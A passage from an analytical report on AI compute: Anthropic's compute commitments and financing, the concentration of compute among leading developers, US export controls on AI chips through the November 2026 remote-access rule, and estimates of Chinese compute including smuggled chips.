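| Lambda | about 41.3 | into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site |

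The seven deals in the table add up to about $644 billion, and other contracts make up the rest. Muppidi and Huang also report a $50 billion deal with the data centre company Fluidstack, which is larger than three of the seven.

Press reports have given very different totals because they counted different things:

- Reuters reported at least $518 billion in September from a confidential draft, as IBTimes UK recounts.
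- Fortune's $542 billion to $567 billion, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* summarises, combined $417 billion of agreements with another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips planned for 2028 to 2031.
- Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up every deal that Anthropic named, including those same Google chips and more than $20 billion from AMD.

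Anthropic's own total excludes the later Google chips and the AMD deal because neither has a fixed dollar commitment (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). Figures for individual suppliers have also changed. Google's minimum, for example, rose from $111 billion in an early draft to $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in November. Muppidi and Huang list the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX contracts together as running through 2036, but only Amazon's lasts that long.

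About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is less certain because it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes from contracts that can be terminated. The remaining obligations, roughly $680 billion, are firmer.

The agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer owes a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers want these terms because a company that builds a data centre borrows most of the money, and its lenders want to know who will pay the rent for the next ten years. Anthropic's promise to pay lets other companies build data centres. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

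Such contracts leave less computing power for everyone else. Erik Bernhardsson, whose company Modal sells computing power, told The New York Times that Anthropic was "gobbling up a lot of the capacity". By May 2026, the hourly rental price of AI chips, which small developers without long contracts pay, had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Epoch AI considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

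The risk for Anthropic is that its own customers make no such promises and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amodei has described demand as a "cone of uncertainty". If Anthropic orders too little computing power, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

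Demand then came in well above that case. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, which made up about half of its compute spending that quarter. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations, and without that charge the company would have made an operating profit despite the expensive compute. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage or capacity limits had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini.

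### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have committed to invest more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Bloomberg calculated that Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic and Google at least 6.6 percent, not counting the notes Amazon has yet to convert into shares. Some of the financing depends on the supply of compute. For example, Amazon's credit facility becomes available as Amazon delivers capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

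Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers. Those sales made up 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. All three companies build competing models. Anthropic warned investors that they can see its prices and could favour their own models, and that moving its work elsewhere would be costly and time-consuming.

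Critics call these deals circular, because the money that a cloud company invests can return to it as payment for computing. The deals matter more for concentration because suppliers invest in developers that will fill their data centres and bring customers to their clouds, and only a few developers are large enough to do both. The developer gains less than it might because it becomes dependent on its supplier. Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence with a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases the chips itself and other firms provide land, power and data centre operations.

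### How far could the share rise?

Epoch AI illustrates the trend with two companies that together have 20 percent of the world's compute. Suppose they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, and after *t* years it is

20 percent × (4/3)ᵗ.

The share doubles when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 ÷ ln (4/3) ≈ 2.4 years. The starting point is close to the actual figure, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows how fast everyone else's compute could grow each year if both rates held.

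| Years from start | The two companies' share | Growth of everyone else's compute in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

At these rates, the two would need more than all the compute in the world after about five and a half years. The five largest American developers together had about 38 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 and would reach 100 percent in less than three and a half years. So the example can't be a forecast beyond the first few years, because either the leaders' growth must slow or total production must grow faster.

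A compute forecast that Romeo Dean published in April 2025 gives some idea of how accurate such projections are. It accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Dean expected the world's stock to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, and the leading developer's share to reach 15 to 20 percent. On that path the stock would have been about 18 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 20 million had been sold by then. The stock tripled in 2025, which was faster than Dean expected. OpenAI's share was about 11 percent, and if its computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, it will have nearly 20 percent at the end of 2027, the top of Dean's range.

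Speeding up production enough for the leaders to keep quadrupling their compute each year would be extremely expensive. Epoch AI projects that the hyperscalers alone will spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A trillion dollars is almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and the spending already takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling the compute produced each year would require spending to roughly triple each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Epoch AI says spending would have to more than double. Even doubling each year would raise it from $1 trillion in 2027 to $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

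Developers are limited by supply as well as money. Anthropic told investors that TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand, and Brown described a "huge shortage" of power and labour. Contracted computing power can also arrive late. The builders of OpenAI's flagship Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, first planned to finish the 1.2-gigawatt site in March 2026. Palladium (2026) reported in July that the site might not have full power until the middle of 2027 and that the parties had cancelled an expansion of nearly another gigawatt.

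If spending stayed flat, the world's stock of compute would still grow for years, and developers could keep training models with what they have. Their compute would grow more slowly, but progress would not stop abruptly.

### Who can still borrow?

Developers depend on outside financing to carry out their plans. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Its evidence was the nearly $50 billion in loans that lenders had provided for Anthropic's American data centres. Anthropic had announced its plan for the data centres when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year.

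About $34.5 billion of that debt paid for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. Investors lent the money to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Broadcom, which makes money from every TPU sold, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that protected debt pays 5.75 percent interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such guarantee, ranks behind the rest for repayment, and pays 8.5 percent. Broadcom's guarantee thus made borrowing cheaper, but some lenders were willing to take the risk without it.

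In a larger deal of the same kind, banks and Blackstone agreed on 26 October to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion if Anthropic defaulted, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the financial system as a whole.

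Technology shares fell sharply that autumn, partly because investors feared that spending on AI was outpacing demand. American stock indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic still raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It sold the shares at $83, above the range it had first proposed, and they closed at just over $97. Companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in a separate $26 billion sale (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*).

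Anthropic received about $79 billion from the public offering. With the private sale and the $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and credit lines it had at the end of September, it could draw on roughly $250 billion. That is more than three times the payments due in the first year, but a little over half of those due by the end of 2030. The rest has to come from customers or new investors.

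Smaller data-centre suppliers were in a weaker position. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 15 percent in November, Patience reports, and Nvidia said its support for such firms would be "disciplined and selective". Lambda missed a deadline for securing a site, which gave Anthropic the right to end a $34.9 billion contract, and Nscale had not yet raised the money for its part. The Information's case that capital has become the main bottleneck rests on what executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda said on a panel, and it is probably right for companies like theirs. The August conclusion therefore still held for the largest developer to test it, but no longer for some of the firms that were supposed to build its data centres.

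A longer slump could widen that gap. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, argues that a bust like the one in American railways would let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railways overbuilt in the nineteenth century, and after the panic of 1893 bankers merged many of the bankrupt lines into a few large systems. In the autumn of 2026, the strongest companies raised money while weaker ones struggled to, which offers some support for Wheeler's argument.

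An oversupply of chips could instead reduce the largest developers' share. Ken Griffin, who runs the investment firm Citadel, compares AI chips to airlines, because both cost little to run once someone has paid for them. "The moment you have overcapacity, pricing goes into freefall," Griffin said. A start-up with no long contracts could then rent chips cheaply, while Anthropic went on paying the prices it agreed to in 2026. But low prices would help small developers only while investors kept funding them, and investors are hard to find in a bust.

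The hyperscalers are probably best placed to survive one, because they have income from other businesses. Under existing contracts, some of Anthropic's capacity could pass to its suppliers. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease on the first gigawatt of TPUs. At Lake Mariner, one of the data centres under construction for Anthropic, Google can take over the lease if Fluidstack stops paying the rent, which would give one of Anthropic's direct competitors control of the building.

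## What do US export controls restrict?

US export controls cover finished AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside them, and the machines that make both. Anyone selling advanced chips to Chinese developers usually needs permission from the US government, whereas American developers are limited only by their budgets and by what their suppliers can build. The chip controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, while the controls on memory and machines limit what China can produce for itself. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists both limits as stated aims of US policy since 2018.

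### How a control works

Most of the controls are licence requirements rather than bans. The exporter applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the exporter gives it a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits, and under a presumption of approval, it normally grants the licence. The review policy can matter more than the licence requirement. Nvidia needed a licence to send an H200 to China both before and after January 2026, but before that month BIS applied a presumption of denial.

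Whether an export needs a licence can depend on the destination, the customer or the use. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the chip rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the rules treat Macau the same way. The rules cover ownership as well as location, so they treat the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company as a Chinese customer.

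BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations, including Huawei, and exporters need a licence to ship them a much wider range of goods. In September 2025 it extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. Less than two months later, during trade talks with China, BIS postponed the change to 10 November 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026).

US controls also cover goods made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only shipments from the United States would miss most of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over a foreign-made item if certain US technology or software was used directly to produce it, or if the plant that made it depends on such technology. The rule covers nearly all advanced chips because nearly all the factories that make them use American tools. In June 2026 the German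 company Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and automotive software worth $72 million, all produced outside the United States, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

### From 2022 to 2024

The first broad controls date from 7 October 2022. BIS required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had the H100's arithmetic performance but slower links, and so needed no licence. BIS also restricted exports of machines and parts to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, which for logic chips meant process nodes of 16 or 14 nm and below.

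In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 TPP or more, less than a third of an H100's score. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. A chip that scores 3,000 TPP on 300 square millimetres has a density of

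3,000 ÷ 300 = 10,

which is above the limit of 5.92 for chips scoring at least 1,600, so it needs a licence despite its modest total. The same rule extended the licence requirement to around 40 countries, and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chipmaking machines.

BIS placed HBM under export control in December 2024 through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Until then, a Chinese chip designer could buy foreign HBM and package it with its own logic dies. The control covers HBM with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a threshold that every type in production at the time exceeded. It applies only to HBM sold separately, so foreign chips that Chinese customers may legally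 buy can still contain it. Two of the three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and BIS restricts their sales through the foreign direct product rule. The December package also extended that rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Under BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except eighteen allies and partners. Most other countries could have received chips up to a national cap, while licence applications for the most sensitive countries would have faced a presumption of denial. A smaller buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's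 *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). American cloud companies could have obtained one authorisation for data centres around the world if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models, which no earlier rule had done.

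Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce it. The earlier controls on China, most of the Middle East and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US rules. It told cloud providers to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use, but did not require a licence for renting out chips.

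In 2025 the US government twice reversed its policy on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to fall below the 2023 limits. The H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400, but its memory moves 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's. In April Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

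### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 TPP and have total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which scores about 16,000 TPP, and AMD's MI325X both qualify. Nvidia's GB200, which counts as 2.53 H100e, scores about 40,000, nearly twice the limit. Eligible chips also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new chip to fit just under the limits.

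An exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay any order from an American customer or use foundry capacity needed for American customers' chips. Each product's total exports to China and Macau, measured in TPP, also can't exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received since the product first shipped. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, China and Macau could get up to 500,000. An older chip with large past sales therefore has more room under the cap than a recent one.

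The chips also can't go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen its customers so that such users can't rent them. The exporter must give BIS a list of anyone in China, Russia, Iran and five other places who will use the chips remotely. A cloud company that buys the chips needs BIS's approval to share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not disclosed in the licence application.

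Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must confirm their specifications, and it can test a sample from each batch. This requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent charge, which is a tariff on imported chips. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country for testing, and the importer pays the tariff when they do. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff's performance thresholds match those of the export rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips when they enter. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the tariff has various exemptions for chips that support the American supply chain.

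The easier review applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences for shipments to China from third countries and for shipments to Chinese companies' sites abroad. A Chinese company could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but probably not for its data centre in Malaysia. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

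### The November 2026 rule

Chinese developers could often rent chips they couldn't buy. The October 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't mention rented computing power. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity isn't an export, because the cloud provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that this led companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand to build data centres to serve China, and those countries rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

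BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reviews these applications case by case. It hasn't explained which factors it will consider, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

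The limit, about 750 H100s, is very small by frontier developers' standards. At 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take roughly 12 to 28 years to do a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but not necessarily far fewer.

The rule closes several ways round the limit:

- An operator can't escape it by splitting chips between sites. The total counts across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole.
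- A customer from another country counts if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
- Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule. If a data centre later starts providing Chinese companies with more than the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence.
- Foreign manufacturers can't rely on the usual exemption for goods with only a small share of US content. A server built abroad around a covered chip needs a licence too.

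On its face, the rule still lets a developer rent smaller amounts from several data centres that have no connection to each other.

Exporters have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Companies that sell chips and servers therefore have to do much of the work of enforcement.

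There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and the company using the exception must file a report online. ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and also trains language models, could rent any number of chips to choose videos, but could use more than 750 H100s' worth for its language models only if the data centre had a licence.

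Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with more than the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 points out that BIS hasn't said what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so it could change the terms before or after the February deadline.

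BIS also reinterpreted the October 2023 rule. It maintains that the phrase "for an entity" always covered chips bought on behalf of a Chinese company, including chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It has told companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. The broad wording of the phrase supports BIS's interpretation, but the agency's earlier advice on cloud services weakens it. If BIS is right, some of the data centres built in South-East Asia since 2023 to serve Chinese customers have been operating in breach of US rules for years.

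### Which shipments need a licence now

The November rule withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Licences for advanced AI chips now depend on various conditions, and the table lists the main ones.

| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| China or Macau, exported from the US, within the January limits | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the conditions |
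| China or Macau, all other controlled chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A Chinese-owned company in another country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| A data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP | Yes, except for recommender systems | Case by case |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is American-owned | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, unless BIS has approved the recipient and all users | Presumption of approval |

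BIS added the five countries from Indonesia to Brazil in November because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The National Law Review reports that when BIS reviews applications, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. For American-owned recipients, the exporter must instead file a monthly report listing the quantity and type of chips, the destination and the users. The government can add more countries and has threatened import restrictions against any that tolerate evasion.

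The UAE has better terms because of a separate agreement. In July 2026 BIS moved it into a group of close US partners and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without a licence. The UAE had committed to match its domestic spending on AI data centres with investment in American ones. Those approvals don't override the limit on remote access, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer.

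Foundries and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they have grounds to show otherwise. The November rule also removes some of those grounds for designers in the countries where chips need a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order advanced chips from TSMC through a firm in a third country, but it can also affect other designers. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as "authorized", so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

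### Chipmaking machines

Controls on chipmaking machines depend mainly on which factory will use them and what it makes. Until 2025, a few foreign chipmakers with factories in China could import most American equipment without individual licences. BIS ended that privilege in August 2025. It said it would license what those companies needed to run their existing factories, but not what they needed to expand them or upgrade their technology.

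BIS can also require a licence for particular shipments by writing to a company, without publishing a new rule. In April 2026 the think tank FDD (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used such letters to restrict equipment shipments to Hua Hong, a Chinese foundry. Hua Hong was reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's production of AI chips for Huawei, and was not under US trade sanctions at the time.

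Penalties for breaking these controls can be large. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for shipping ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon, to a Chinese company on the Entity List after assembling them in South Korea. The law caps the penalty at twice the value of the machines, which was about $126 million.

American companies don't make the most important machines for printing chip patterns, so the controls depend on allies. The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and requires licences for some of its immersion deep ultraviolet machines, an older type (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

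### What Congress is considering

Congress may soon put some of these controls into law, where a president can't reverse them as easily as a BIS rule. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add three export control bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that his was the last approval they needed. The bills had gained support after a scandal involving Nvidia and its Singapore customer Megaspeed, which was accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

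As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving individual licences for certain chip exports to China. Congress could block a sale by passing a joint resolution in that time. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A joint resolution normally needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto, so the notice may matter more than the power to block sales.

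The Chip Security Act is meant to show where chips end up after they leave the United States. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes location trackers on some chips.

The MATCH Act would address the gap between American and allied controls on chipmaking machines. The Senate version gives the government 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt comparable restrictions. If diplomacy fails and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign companies' equipment itself. The bill covers immersion deep ultraviolet machines and would require licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing them. Factories depend on ASML for maintenance, so the bill could affect machines China already has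 as well as new sales. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government was working to stop the bill from passing.

The Remote Access Security Act, which isn't one of the three bills that Scott cleared, would give BIS explicit power to require licences for remote use of controlled chips. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed it by a large majority in mid-January. In June the New York congressman Mike Lawler proposed adding it to the defence bill (Lawler, 2026, *Remote Access Security Act*).

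The November rule already does much of what this bill would allow, but its legal basis is less secure. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. A company challenging the rule in court could cite that request as evidence that the 2018 export control law doesn't cover cloud services. If the bill isn't law when the current Congress ends in January, it will lapse, and BIS will have to defend the rule under the 2018 law as it stands.

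## How much compute can Chinese developers reach?

Chinese organisations could use roughly 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) around the end of 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis that the newsletter ChinaTalk published in spring 2026. That is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide by then. The range is wide, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, because outsiders can see little of the smuggling or of the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first part, estimated four sources of compute separately.

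| Source | H100e | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chips diverted to China despite US controls | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |

About 1.8 million H100e of this is inside China.

### Legal purchases

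Nvidia sold nearly all the chips that Chinese buyers imported legally. Each round of US controls changed which ones they could get.

| Period | Main chips | Number sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD's sales added about 22,000 H100e. These figures are more reliable than the others because the sellers are public companies that report revenue from China. The A100 figure is the least reliable, since Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and outsiders have to guess China's share.

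The H100e measure probably understates what China got from the H20, which ChinaTalk considers arguably better than the H100 for inference despite its low arithmetic score. Counting each H20 as one H100 for inference would raise the estimate of legal purchases from 460,000 H100e to about 1.7 million. The lower figure is more accurate for training.

The January 2026 rule that let Nvidia apply to sell the H200 to China had not given Chinese developers any more computing power by May. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported that no H200s had shipped, although Nvidia had licences and orders. The US government required buyers to use the chips inside China, but Beijing had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations. It is unclear whether any H200s reached China between May and November, when Nvidia said it had stopped selling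 them, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already said the company's share of the Chinese market was zero.

The licences could still matter a great deal if both governments changed their policies. A shipment of 500,000 H200s, counted as one H100-equivalent (H100e) each, would provide more computing power than all the AI chips China has legally imported since 2020.

### Diverted chips

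Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about 3 percent of the world's compute and roughly a third of the compute inside China. The share falls to a little over a fifth if one also counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, using ChinaTalk's figure. At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of the AI compute inside China would be smuggled.

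Epoch AI drew on two kinds of evidence, one of which is indictments and press investigations about chips that left legitimate supply chains or went missing. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the total. US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers (about 141,000 H100e), and about 111,000 H100e of chips appear to be missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Few of these allegations have gone through a court. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say most of the servers went to China, but the only amount they specify is $510 million.

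The other kind of evidence comes from sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in about three months of 2025, while the US was blocking sales of the H20. After allowing for undetected smuggling, the estimate is about 530,000 H100e based on smuggling cases and about 700,000 based on the market evidence. That allowance is the largest source of uncertainty, because Epoch AI thinks anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling has been detected.

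ChinaTalk's median of 452,000 is lower than Epoch AI's but well inside its range. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth about two and a half H100s. It estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

In September 2026 Epoch AI checked the estimate against trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises the result: China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to match. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about

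3.2 ÷ 2.5 × 141,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e.

Two countries' customs records can differ for legitimate reasons, and the servers may include some from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, so the full 180,000 can't be counted as additional. Still, the gap suggests that the true total is at least the low end of Epoch AI's range, because Malaysia is only one of several routes.

Records of individual shipments account for far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, or fewer than a thousand H100e at the same prices. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips in six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Even so, most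 of the 660,000 is inferred from allegations and market reports, and investigators have traced only a small part of it from seller to buyer.

Smuggling continued after the period Epoch AI studied. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged the owner of a computer supplier with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The same month, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had declared as electronic components. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, building contracts and similar documents and found projects worth over $3 billion that depended on restricted Nvidia processors, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. That sum includes buildings and power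 as well as chips.

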